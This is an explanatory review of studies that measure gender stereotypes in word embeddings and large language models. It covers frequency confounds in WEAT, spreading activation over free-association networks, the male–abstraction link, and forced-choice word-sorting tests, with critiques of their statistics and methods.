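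They also found that the LLMs sharply distinguish names from ordinary nouns. Distances are smaller for names, which people also sort faster. This cannot explain the reversal on its own, because small distances combined with fast responses would produce a correlation in the expected direction. But it shows that a model's distances can correlate with response times for reasons unrelated to gender. The main analysis predicted the response times themselves, not the difference between consistent and inconsistent blocks, so anything that makes a word easier to sort can raise the correlation. The baseline adjusted for word length and frequency, but not for whether the word was a name.

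The study is therefore better evidence of convergence for word2vec than for LLMs. Even for word2vec, the evidence comes from a single IAT with one set of words, and other words might give different results. The results for the two halves of the participants were almost identical, as were the overall patterns for 2009, 2014 and 2019, but this shows only that the human averages are stable. Some of the 675 variants would also fit well by luck, since all were compared on the same few words. The researchers acknowledge that a selective analyst could find a high-performing model in any of the four families.

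A follow-up study, *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge* (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026), removed one possible weakness by analysing individual responses instead of averages. Across 4.7 million responses from 42,849 people, older models such as word2vec generally did better than LLMs. On present evidence, LLM vectors are not a better guide to people's response times than these simpler vectors. The newest LLMs in the larger comparison were versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, so this may not hold for current models.

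### Word frequency

Word vectors reflect how common a word is as well as what it means, and this can look like a gender association. In the English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and trained new vectors on the shuffled text. Shuffling removed each word's context without changing its frequency, so no real association could remain. Common words still came out as male with both GloVe and word2vec, and rare words came out as female with GloVe.

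In another experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted sentences containing "he" to reduce the word's frequency, to as few as about 10,000 occurrences. They left "she" almost unchanged. Once "he" was rare enough, GloVe placed "war" and "battle" further towards the female side than "hostess", and "lioness" further towards the male side than "wrestler".

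The WEAT is partly protected against this because it subtracts one set of target words' associations from the other's. If frequency pushes both sets towards "male" by the same amount, the shift cancels out, but not if one set is much more common than the other.

Differences in word frequency can make such comparisons misleading, as a study of racial bias shows. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Areas whose vectors showed more anti-Black bias also had higher average scores on the race IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. After the researchers adjusted for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, the relationship fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. They did not test gender, but the frequency of gendered words may also differ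 between languages, which could affect comparisons such as Lewis and Lupyan's.

Van Loon's team recommend adjusting for word frequency or using vectors that do not encode it. Valentini's team favour a measure based on how often a word appears near female terms and near male terms, relative to how common those terms are. In their tests, this measure did not depend on word frequency, although it leaned slightly towards "male" throughout. It also misses indirect links, such as those between synonyms that appear in similar sentences but rarely together.

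### The choice of words

A WEAT result can also depend on which words stand for a concept. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the gender terms were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". A researcher could therefore, deliberately or accidentally, choose terms that produce a desired result.

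Common phrases can also distort the results. In the GloVe vectors that Porshnev and colleagues used, "business" is closer to "family" than to "career". They suggest the reason is the phrase "family business", which has nothing to do with gender. Longer word lists reduce the influence of any one odd word, but the original gender tests had only eight words per set.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reanalysed such tests without first averaging each word list, so its estimates kept the variation between words. It concluded that lists as short as those commonly used usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias, and that the differences in similarity tend to be small. This is compatible with the large values of *d* in the earlier work, since *d* can be large even when the underlying differences are tiny. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing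 the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, examined how consistent scores were across choices of words, scoring rules and the random numbers that start a training run, and urged researchers to apply these measures more critically.

The original lists are still in use. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new measure of association for language models, tests it on all ten of Caliskan's word sets.

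The WEAT can also be applied to whole texts instead of short lists of words. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to 20 artificial job postings written in agentic language and 20 in communal language, using two recent embedding models (programs that turn text into vectors) from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. In both models, the agentic postings were closer to male terms, whether the researchers used only the job titles or the full descriptions (*d* between 1.01 and 1.45). The direction matches the human stereotype and does not depend on a few individual words, although the choice of gender terms still matters.

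### Models whose vectors are closed

All of these tests require a model's word vectors. Porshnev and colleagues chose models from Meta and Mistral partly because those companies publish their models' internal numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those of GPT, Claude and Gemini, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison on these models. Google does release Gemma, but results for a Gemma embedding model do not show what associations Gemini has.

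Developers of open models disclose little about the training text, so outsiders cannot trace an association back to the sentences that produced it, whereas they can with a word2vec model they have trained themselves. LLMs also split many words into pieces. Mistral's model divides "Michelle" into "Mic", "hel" and "le", but it divides a lower-case "michelle" differently and so gives it a different vector. Capitalisation made a difference in the comparison with response times, where all the LLM results in the top ten used capitalised names.

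An LLM's vector for a word also changes with the surrounding sentence, but these comparisons used single words. Porshnev and colleagues recommend combining vector tests, which need few resources, with tests of what a model does. The results may differ, since *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable link between bias in vectors and bias in the programs that use them. For closed models, researchers can run only the second kind of test, in which they give the model a word or a task and record what it writes.

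## Free associations: compassionate, forceful and the paths between words

Free association is one of the simplest tasks to give a closed model. People can do the same task, so their answers are easier to compare with the model's than response times are with word vectors. Abramski and colleagues used free associations to test how strongly people and three models link traits such as "compassionate" and "forceful" with women and men.

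The researchers joined all the answers into a network and measured how easily one word leads to another. This picks up many links that counting direct answers would miss. "Feminine" and "compassionate", for example, may be closely related even if nobody gives one in response to the other, because both lead to "gentle".

### The LLM World of Words

Abramski and colleagues first built a collection of model answers, the LLM World of Words. They took the cue words from Small World of Words, the large collection of human free associations, and gave them to Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted each model for the first three words it associated with the cue and included one example, "water, beach, sun" for "sea". They repeated the prompt 100 times for each cue to match the 100 sets of human answers.

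Those 100 repetitions vary only because the model chooses its words partly at random, so they are not quite equivalent to answers from 100 people with different lives. Across all the cues, people gave 116,640 different responses, Llama 3 gave 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275. Some of this variety is noise. For example, Mistral often answered "input", "output" or "association", apparently because similar words appeared in its instructions.

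In the network, each word is a point, and a link's weight is the number of times that one word was the response to the other. If the responses go both ways, the link takes the larger number, so 20 in one direction and 25 in the other give a weight of 25. The researchers removed words that are not in WordNet, a large database of English, and links that occurred only once. They then kept the largest connected part of the network, so that a path exists between any two words.

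| Network | Words | Links | Average links per word | Human links missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 | – |
| Mistral | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 | 69% |
| Llama 3 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 | 70% |
| Haiku | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 | 84% |

The last column covers only links between words that both networks contain. Even among those words, each model lacks more than two-thirds of the links that people make. The models could still match human gender stereotypes, since a stereotype depends more on the overall pattern of links than on any single link.

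### How activation spreads

The method relies on a long-standing theory in psychology that encountering one word makes related words easier to recall. Someone who has just heard "hospital" is more likely to think of "doctor" than someone who has just heard "school". A computer can imitate this by placing an amount of "activation" on a starting word, called the prime, and letting it flow along the links between words.

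Abramski's team used a program that Siew (2019) describes in *spreadr*. At each step, every word keeps a fixed share of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours. In a network with weighted links, the neighbours receive activation in proportion to the weights:

activation passed from A to B = (1 − *r*) × activation of A × (weight of the link between A and B ÷ total weight of A's links)

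Here *r* is the share that a word keeps, which was one half in the gender analysis.

A small invented network shows how this works. It has five links: "feminine" to "gentle" (weight 30), "feminine" to "strong" (10), "masculine" to "gentle" (10), "masculine" to "strong" (30) and "gentle" to "compassionate" (40). The prime, "feminine", starts with 80 units of activation.

| Word | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
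|---|---|---|---|
| feminine | 80 | 40 | 26.9 |
| gentle | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| strong | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| masculine | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| compassionate | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

In the first step, "feminine" keeps 40 units and passes on the other 40. Three-quarters of its link weight leads to "gentle", so "gentle" receives 30 units and "strong" receives 10. In the second step, "gentle" keeps 15 units and passes on 15. The link to "compassionate" accounts for half of the total link weight of "gentle", which is 80, so "compassionate" receives 7.5 units.

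If "masculine" is the prime instead, only 10 units of activation reach "gentle" in the first step, and "compassionate" receives 2.5 in the second. Neither prime links directly to "compassionate" in the network, but "feminine" activates it three times as strongly as "masculine" does.

In the real networks, the starting activation equals the number of words. The process runs for twice as many steps as there are links between the two most distant words. The number of steps matters because activation gradually spreads through the whole network, whatever the prime. If the small example ran indefinitely, "compassionate" would end up with 13.3 units from either prime, so the difference between the primes would disappear. Siew calls the choice of settings "somewhat arbitrary" and advises researchers to check that their results hold across a range of values. Abramski's team used the default setting,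 in which each word keeps half of its activation.

Abramski and colleagues also checked whether activation predicts how fast people recognise words. In a lexical decision task, people see a prime and then decide whether a second string of letters is a real word. They recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "doctrine". Across 50 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, more activation went with faster responses, as the theory predicts. The correlation between activation and response time was −0.63 in the network made from people's own answers and between −0.61 and −0.66 in the models' networks, so the models' networks predicted people's speed about as well as the human one. The vectors of large language models did worse in the comparison with the gender-career IAT, where the correlations ran in the wrong direction.

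However, these 50 targets were an easy test. For every target, the related prime had sped people up by at least 0.68 standard deviations, so a network could do well just by distinguishing related words from unrelated ones. Siew chose 100 targets at random, used a different collection of human associations, and found correlations of only about −0.25 to −0.27. Spreading activation seems to reflect how people process words, but only roughly.

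### Measuring the stereotype

For the gender analysis, Abramski and colleagues used five pairs of primes: woman and man, female and male, girl and boy, mother and father, and feminine and masculine. They measured how much activation each prime sent to 50 adjectives from an earlier study of gendered wording in job advertisements. The 25 stereotypically female adjectives include "compassionate", "gentle" and "supportive", but also "submissive" and "nagging". The 25 stereotypically male ones include "forceful", "ambitious" and "logical", but also "greedy" and "reckless".

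Some words receive a lot of activation from any prime because they have many links. To correct for this, the researchers normalised the activation levels. For each prime, they divided every word's activation by the square root of the sum of the squared activations (the L2 norm). They then did the same for each word across all the primes. In the small two-prime example, this turns the 7.5 and 2.5 units on "compassionate" into about 0.95 and 0.30.

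The final step compares the two primes in each pair:

- For a female adjective, the difference is the activation from the female prime minus the activation from the male prime.
- For a male adjective, it is the activation from the male prime minus the activation from the female prime.

A positive difference always fits the stereotype. In the example, the difference for "compassionate" is about 0.65. With five pairs of primes, the 25 female and 25 male adjectives give 125 differences each.

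The researchers tested each set with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and then checks whether the positive ones have more of the high ranks than the negative ones. Judging by the published values, the effect size (which is not Cohen's *d*) is the test's *z* score divided by the square root of the number of differences. It is 0 when positive and negative ranks balance and has a maximum of 0.87 for 125 differences.

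This effect size, like the one in the Word Embedding Association Test, measures how consistent the differences are more than how large they are. A network would still score 0.87 if all 125 differences were positive but tiny.

### Are people's stereotypes the strongest?

All four networks contained stereotypes about both women and men. The 2025 paper, which ranks people's as the strongest overall and Mistral's as the weakest, presents the effect sizes in a bar chart. An earlier source gives exact figures: the December 2024 preprint in which Abramski and colleagues first described the LLM World of Words. (The version that a journal published in 2025 leaves the gender results out.)

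| Network | Female adjectives | Male adjectives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| Haiku | 0.669 | 0.412 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 0.153 | 0.722 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.323 | 0.200 | 0.26 |

The preprint subtracts the male prime from the female prime for both sets of adjectives, so its figures for male adjectives are negative. The table reverses their sign to match the later paper. Otherwise the two analyses appear to measure the same thing. They use the same networks, primes, adjectives and statistical test, and the figures follow the pattern the later paper describes. The preprint does not specify which norm it used, but the later paper found the same gender pattern with both norms it tried.

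People have the strongest stereotypes on average, but not in every comparison. Llama 3's effect for male adjectives is slightly larger than the human effect (0.722 versus 0.695), and Haiku's effect for female adjectives is almost as large as the human one. Both gaps are too small to mean much. The 125 differences in each set are far from independent, because they reuse the same ten primes and 25 adjectives within a single network, and the preprint includes no margin of error.

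Llama 3's stereotypes about men are similar to people's, but it shows only a weak trace of people's stereotypes about women. Haiku is similar to people in its stereotypes about women and has weaker ones about men. Mistral's stereotypes about both men and women are in the same direction as people's but much weaker.

Llama 3's result for female adjectives is only just significant. An effect of 0.153 with 125 differences corresponds to a *z* score of about 1.7, which passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only in a one-sided test (one that looks for a difference only in the predicted direction). Positive differences account for about 59 per cent of the sum of ranks, compared with about 90 per cent in the human network.

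The preprint also correlates the activation levels in each model's network with those in the human one. For female adjectives, the correlation was 0.33 for Llama 3, 0.63 for Haiku and 0.67 for Mistral. For male adjectives, all three were close to 0.65. Mistral therefore resembles people at least as much as Haiku does on this measure, although its stereotypes are far weaker. This can happen because activation levels also reflect differences unrelated to the contrast between women and men, such as whether "mother" activates an adjective more than "girl" does.

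Some words followed the stereotype in all four networks. "Forceful" received much more activation from "masculine" than from "feminine", and "mother" was strongly linked to "nurturing". But the choice of prime made a big difference. "Masculine" strongly activated many of the male adjectives, whereas "father" activated many of them only weakly. A study that used only "mother" and "father" as primes would probably have found weaker stereotypes about men.

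The clearest exception is Haiku's link between "courageous" and "female". One reversal among 50 adjectives is not strong evidence that Haiku's associations with courage are unusual. Its network has only about eight links per word, so a few answers can redirect a lot of activation.

### The paths between words

The networks also show which words lie between a prime and an adjective. Abramski and colleagues drew the paths from "feminine" and "masculine" to "compassionate" and "forceful" for people and for Haiku. They coloured each word along these paths by whether human raters consider it positive or negative.

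Paths between stereotype-consistent pairs were typically shorter in both networks. In Haiku's network, only "gentle" lies between "feminine" and "compassionate", while the paths from "masculine" to "compassionate" appear to require three intermediate words: "gender", then either "woman" or "human", then "gentle".

People's paths contained many words related to sex for the stereotype-inconsistent pairs but none for the stereotype-consistent pairs. Haiku's paths contained none for any pair. This absence may have more to do with how companies train chatbots to handle sexual content than with gender stereotypes.

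The human path from "feminine" to "forceful" also contained more negative words than positive ones, while the reverse was true of the path from "masculine" to "compassionate". Abramski's team suggest that people may judge women who break the stereotype more harshly than men who do. But the paths end at different adjectives, and "forceful" is close in meaning to unpleasant words such as "aggressive", so a path to it may contain negative words wherever it starts. It would be fairer to compare the paths to "forceful" from "feminine" and from "masculine".

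The paper contradicts itself on whether the same is true of Haiku. According to the results section, Haiku resembles people in having more negative words between "feminine" and "forceful" than between "masculine" and "compassionate". According to the discussion section, negative words connect the stereotype-inconsistent pairs in people but not in Haiku, so human biases often involve feelings whereas model biases are largely statistical. The diagram of Haiku's paths supports the results section, since it includes "bitchy", "pushy" and "weak". The broader conclusion about feelings therefore has little support.

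Path lengths also need to be interpreted with some caution. The paper describes Haiku's knowledge as simpler than people's, partly because its paths contain fewer words and its stereotype-inconsistent paths are longer. But a network with eight links per word will usually have longer and less varied paths than one with 26, whatever the topic. Haiku's network is sparse mainly because the model gave similar answers each time it saw a cue, which may only mean that its answers vary less than those of 100 different people.

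### How far the results apply

Three models are a small sample. All date from 2024 or earlier, and none belongs to the GPT or Gemini families. Newer models may well differ, since Abramski's team had previously found that negative associations with science and mathematics became progressively weaker in newer versions of GPT.

The human benchmark is also narrow, since most participants in Small World of Words were native English speakers from countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. It is unclear how well these associations predict behaviour, such as whom a person or model would recommend for a job.

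Another weakness is that each spelling has only one point in the network, even if it has several meanings. The researchers cite "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour. Several of the gender adjectives have the same problem. "Kind" can also mean "type", and "warm" can describe the weather, so some of their activation is unrelated to personality.

The L1 norm, which divides by the sum of the values instead of the square root of the sum of their squares, gave the same gender pattern as the L2 norm. This agreement makes the gender findings more reliable. However, the two norms gave different results when the researchers used the method to study emotions towards American political parties. With the L2 norm, people appeared to feel both more joy and more sadness towards Republicans. The researchers chose the L1 norm because its results fitted a theory that opposite emotions should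 attach to opposite parties. Choosing a norm this way is risky because it favours the results a researcher expects.

The method also does not always make people look the most biased. For sexual orientation, people's associations were almost equally positive for every group, while all three models' associations were more positive for some groups than others. Pooling many people's answers is therefore unlikely to explain the strong human result for gender.

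### Abstract words and men

The 50 adjectives came from a list of words already known for their gender associations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) tested whether, across the whole vocabulary, abstract words such as "justice" lean towards men and concrete words such as "rock" lean towards women. They based this hypothesis on common stereotypes that connect women with the body and emotional warmth, and men with reasoning.

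In earlier studies, people had rated 39,953 words and 62,889 phrases from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Guilbeault and Desikan gave each one a gender score. They subtracted the word vector for "woman" from the one for "man", repeated this for four similar pairs such as "she" and "he", and averaged the results to get a direction running from female to male. The gender score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the vector for the word or phrase.

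They did this in 12 models, ranging from word2vec and GloVe to recent embedding models. None of them is a chatbot. The model labeled "GPT4" in the paper's charts is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, not the GPT-4 that answers questions.

In all 12 models, terms with a stronger male association tended to be more abstract. The correlation between male association and concreteness averaged −0.174, which means the two measures share about 3 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). The most female tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most male tenth.

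For single words, the average correlation was −0.085, which explains less than 1 per cent of the variation, and one model showed a small reversal. A word's abstractness therefore barely predicts whether it leans male. The effect was larger for phrases, at −0.252, but the frequency, length and grammatical type of their words accounted for about half of it.

The effect for single words is small but fairly robust. Word frequency, which can create false gender associations in word vectors, does not explain it. After the researchers adjusted for frequency, length, emotional tone and several other properties, the relationship was still about −0.10. In 33 of 35 groups of words on similar topics, the most abstract third leaned further towards men than the most concrete third. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and female, while "justify" and "condone"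 were abstract and male.

The pattern also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.27. The Dutch result, however, depended heavily on which words defined gender. With only the words for "man" and "woman", the correlation was positive (+0.24). It was also positive with pronouns, probably because the Dutch word for "she" also means "they". Averaging several unambiguous pairs, such as "father" and "mother", gave the negative correlation.

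Guilbeault and Desikan found a similar tendency in Google Images. Men made up 67 per cent of the faces in more than 11 million pictures, and a larger share in the results for abstract search terms. The correlation between a search term's concreteness and the male share was −0.22 when the researchers counted searches without any faces as 0 per cent male, but only −0.07 when they left those searches out.

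They then analyzed free associations from Small World of Words and the LLM World of Words. For each cue, they averaged the gender scores of the responses, giving more weight to common ones, and correlated this average with the cue's concreteness. The table shows the mean of the correlations obtained with each of the 12 models' gender scores, and the correlation using only the OpenAI model's scores.

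| Source of responses | Average of 12 scoring models | OpenAI scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Haiku | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Mistral | −0.14 | −0.22 |

Abstract cues led to more male responses from people and from all three chatbot models. By this measure, Llama 3 was the most biased with either set of scores, and Mistral was about as biased as people or slightly less. The paper reports identical human averages for the original Small World of Words and the version that Abramski's team cleaned, but the two results don't independently confirm each other because both use the same people's answers.

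The results also varied with the model that supplied the gender scores. Of 60 correlations, 51 were significantly negative, six were not significant, and three were positive. All three positive correlations came from scoring the chatbots' responses with ConceptNet, a set of word vectors that includes expert knowledge about how concepts are related.

Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that people and AI models have internalised a link between men and abstraction, but there is a simpler explanation. People probably tend to answer abstract cues with other abstract words, such as "law" or "truth" for "justice". Word vectors already place abstract words slightly towards the male side, so those answers would get male scores even if nobody was thinking of men. In earlier work, the researchers had compared this kind of gender score with people's own judgements, which makes the scores more credible but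 does not rule out this explanation. A better test would check whether the pattern remains after adjusting for how abstract the responses are.

A link between men and abstraction also cannot explain the results for "compassionate" and "forceful". In Guilbeault and Desikan's data, verbs, adverbs and adjectives were all abstract, but of these only verbs and adverbs leaned male. "Compassionate" and "forceful" are both adjectives for abstract qualities, yet people and models link "compassionate" with women and "forceful" with men.

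## Word-sorting tests given to chatbots

The LLM Word Association Test asks a model to sort given words between a man and a woman, unlike a free-association task, in which the model chooses its own words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it from the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The new test needs only a prompt and a reply, so it also works on closed models such as GPT and Claude.

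### The prompt and the score

The prompt contains two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a shuffled list of words, half related to careers ("office", "salary") and half to family ("wedding", "relatives"). The model has to write one of the two names after each word, with no option to answer "either". The prompt doesn't mention gender. *Could you be wrong* (2025), which builds on this test, says that the bias counts as implicit partly because the model outputs only the word pairs.

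The score adds the stereotype-consistent shares of the two word sets and subtracts 1:

score = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

Suppose a model sorts 16 words like this:

| | Ben | Julia |
|---|---|---|
| 8 career words | 6 | 2 |
| 8 family words | 1 | 7 |

The score is 6/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.625. If Ben got every career word and Julia every family word, the score would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the reverse would give −1. A model that split both sets evenly would score 0, but so would one that gave Ben all 16 words (1 + 0 − 1). A score of 0 therefore means the model did not separate career words from family words by gender, even if it strongly preferred one name.

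The formula that Bai's team published instead divides by the number of words each name received, which in this example gives 6/7 + 7/9 − 1 = 0.63. But their own worked example divides by the size of each word set, as do Apsel and Jones (2026) in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The two methods usually give similar results, but not when a model gives almost all the words to one name. If Ben got all the career words and seven of the family words, the score would be 0.13 by set size and 0.53 by the published formula, because Julia's only word was a family word.

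### Scores for career, science and power

Bai and colleagues took word lists for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health from existing Implicit Association Tests. In spring 2024, they tested eight models, running each list 50 times per model with each of four prompt versions, for a total of 33,600 prompts.

Three of the lists concern stereotypes about women and men. The career list pairs names with career and family words. The science list pairs words such as "uncle" and "daughter" with seven sciences and seven humanities subjects. The power list pairs names with "command", "confident", "dominant" and "strong" on one side and "follow", "submissive", "timid" and "weak" on the other. The power list comes closest to the agentic traits that people associate with men, but it contrasts power with weakness rather than warmth. None of the lists tests communal traits such as "compassionate".

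The first eight rows of the table show the results for the original prompt, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In those rows, an asterisk marks scores that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last four rows are from Apsel and Jones, who gave the same lists to newer models.

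| Model | Career | Science | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01* | 0.00* |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01* | 0.03* | 0.08* |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00* | 0.07* | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04* | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
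| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

No score is negative, so no model reversed any of the three stereotypes. Across the first eight models, the average scores were 0.36 for career, 0.30 for science and 0.26 for power. A career score of 0.36 means the models sorted about 68 per cent of the words in line with the stereotype, compared with 50 per cent for an even split.

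Bai's team write that the link between boys and science appeared in all eight models. All eight averages are above zero, but three are too close to zero to count as evidence of the link. In one example, which scores 0.43, GPT-4 assigned five sciences to "boy" and two to "girl". The team describe the model as 250 per cent more likely to associate science with boys, but five is 2.5 times two, so the increase is 150 per cent.

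The smallest models had the lowest scores, but this may not mean they have weaker stereotypes. A model that understood the task poorly and sorted the words at random would also average zero. Llama 2 Chat 7B scored close to zero on nearly every list, including the race lists on which the large models had near-perfect scores.

The newer models mostly score at least as high as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Apsel and Jones tested the newer models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and switching it on greatly reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

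### Small changes to the prompt

The scores depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. The second and third versions of the prompt kept the same words to sort but changed the instruction, for example from "pick" to "choose between". This raised Llama 2 Chat 70B's career score from 0.04 to 0.38 in one version and 0.65 in the other. Claude 3 Opus's score varied less, at 0.95, 0.88 and 1.00.

The fourth version replaced the words to be sorted with synonyms that GPT-4 had generated, such as "nuptials", "kinfolk" and "commerce". GPT-4's career score fell from 0.76 to 0.17, and the average for all eight models fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The averages for science and power hardly changed, at 0.26 and 0.29. One possible reason is that the models were trained on published descriptions of the IAT that included the original career and family words. Another is that people rarely use words like "kinfolk",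 so the models had less chance to learn a gender association for them.

Even so, the average for each of the three topics was significantly above zero in all four versions, so the direction of the stereotype is much more reliable than any particular score.

Scores can also change over time. GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 on power in the main study, but it had scored 0.51 in a pilot study a few months earlier.

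### The contrast with direct questions

Bai and colleagues also gave GPT-4, one of the best-performing models at the time, three existing bias tests and found almost no bias. One test, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions that a reader can't answer from the text provided. GPT-4 correctly picked no one in 99.8 per cent of such questions about gender. On another test, of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, it answered yes for 90.3 per cent of women and 89.5 per cent of men.

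The researchers report these checks only for GPT-4, although the paper's title describes language models in general as "explicitly unbiased". The contrast may also reflect the available answers more than a difference between implicit and explicit bias. On BBQ, a model can answer that it can't tell, while the sorting test forces it to choose. A model could follow the same policy on both tests, avoiding stereotypes when it has a neutral option and using them when it has no other basis for choosing.

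Telling GPT-4 to treat everyone equally reduced its average score over all 21 lists from 0.40 to 0.24. The score therefore depends on how the model interprets the request as well as on the associations it has learned.

### From sorting words to making decisions

The companion Relative Decision Test checks whether the associations affect a model's recommendations. For the career stereotype, the model first writes short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia. It then chooses which of them should lead a workshop on, for example, management and which should lead one on weddings. In the science version, it chooses which of two relatives should take a physics class and which a history class. In the power version, it chooses which of two colleagues should be the leader and which the supporter. The score is the share of stereotypical decisions, so 50 per cent is neutral.

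The eight models made the stereotypical choice in 74 per cent of career decisions, 67 per cent of science decisions and 63 per cent of power decisions. In three other versions of the test, with new scenarios or synonyms, the figures ranged from 60 to 71 per cent for career, 65 to 71 for science and 48 to 72 for power, with the power stereotype disappearing in one version.

Some models with low association scores still made mostly stereotypical decisions. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 0.00 on the career list but made the stereotypical choice 72 per cent of the time. Alpaca had an association score of 0.11 and made the stereotypical choice 80 per cent of the time.

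Bai and colleagues tested the link more directly by having GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, and analysed 617 of the resulting pairs. Each extra point on the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical or otherwise discriminatory decision by 2.68. This figure applies to odds, not probability, although the paper calls it an increase in the "chance". In their statistical model, the probability of such a decision is about 61 per cent at a score of 0 and 81 per cent at a score of 1.

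The association score improved predictions only modestly, reaching 0.10 on a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the same probability every time. A score based on OpenAI's word vectors reached 0.015. These figures combine all 21 stereotypes, and the strength of the link varied between categories, so they don't show how well the test predicts decisions about gender.

The combined prompt may also overstate the link, because a language model's earlier output influences what it writes next. GPT-4 had just written "wedding – Julia" when it had to decide who should lead a workshop on weddings. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which limits what the decisions can show about ordinary use.

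Some of the bias probably enters through the profiles. In one example, GPT-4 recommended Daniel for a workshop on "professional" because of his corporate experience, and Julia for one on "home" because of her interest in home management. The model had invented both backgrounds from their names. The recommendations were reasonable given those backgrounds, so the stereotype lay mainly in the profiles.

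Forcing a choice between two people also increases the bias. When GPT-4 wrote about only one person and answered yes or no, it showed much less bias. Its score for agreeing that a female student should study science was 91 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities. When a man and a woman must take different classes, even a slight preference for the humanities is enough for the model to assign the woman to history every time.

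### Comparing the scores with people's

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with human IAT scores, because the IAT measures reaction times and their test does not. They depart somewhat from this advice when they write, in discussing race, that people's associations do not reach GPT-4's level of confidence and extremity.

Comparing direction is still reasonable, because a positive score fits the stereotype on both tests. Most people tested on the IAT score above zero for career and science, and so do most of the larger models. The power results also agree in direction with opinion polls, in which Americans see men as more agentic. Across these three stereotypes, the models' scores are clearly above zero, and so agree with people in direction, except for most of the small models' scores, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on power, and Llama 2 Chat 70B on career.

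The sizes of the human and model scores cannot be compared, because the human *D* score is based on response times and the model score on shares of words. The average human *D* score for gender and career in Chugh's data was 0.39, and the average career score of Bai's eight models was 0.36, but the similarity is a coincidence. GPT-4's score of 0.76 likewise does not mean that its stereotype is twice as strong as the average person's.

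The test can also turn a weak association into a perfect score. Suppose a model gives "Ben" a probability of 55 per cent after each career word and "Julia" a probability of 55 per cent after each family word. If it picks names at random according to these probabilities, its score will average 0.10. If it always picks the more likely name, it will score 1. Changing this setting doesn't change the underlying association. People who take the IAT don't choose between answers, because each word has a correct key. A fairer comparison would give people the same list on paper and score their answers in the same way.

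Comparisons between models also depend on the method. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test on more than 50 models but recorded only the direction of each result, so a lean of one word counted as much as a perfect split. Across all their topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 98 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 25 per cent. In Bai's data, which measure how far each answer leans, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.23 and Claude 3 Opus 0.41. This reversal, which the scoring rule may partly explain, makes either ranking hard to trust on its own.

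### The test in five languages

In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) ran the sorting test on GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. They translated the prompt and word lists with DeepL and set the model to give its most likely answer. Gender scores were low compared with those for age and race. The French score was below 0.1, which means GPT-4 hardly separated the words by gender, while the English score showed a clearer bias. This suggests that a result in English may not hold for the same model in another language.

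The gender score probably also includes a list about sexual orientation, which Bai's team put in the same category. In their English data, adding that list lowers GPT-4's gender average from 0.53 to 0.37. A model with a low combined score could therefore still show a strong gender stereotype about careers or science.

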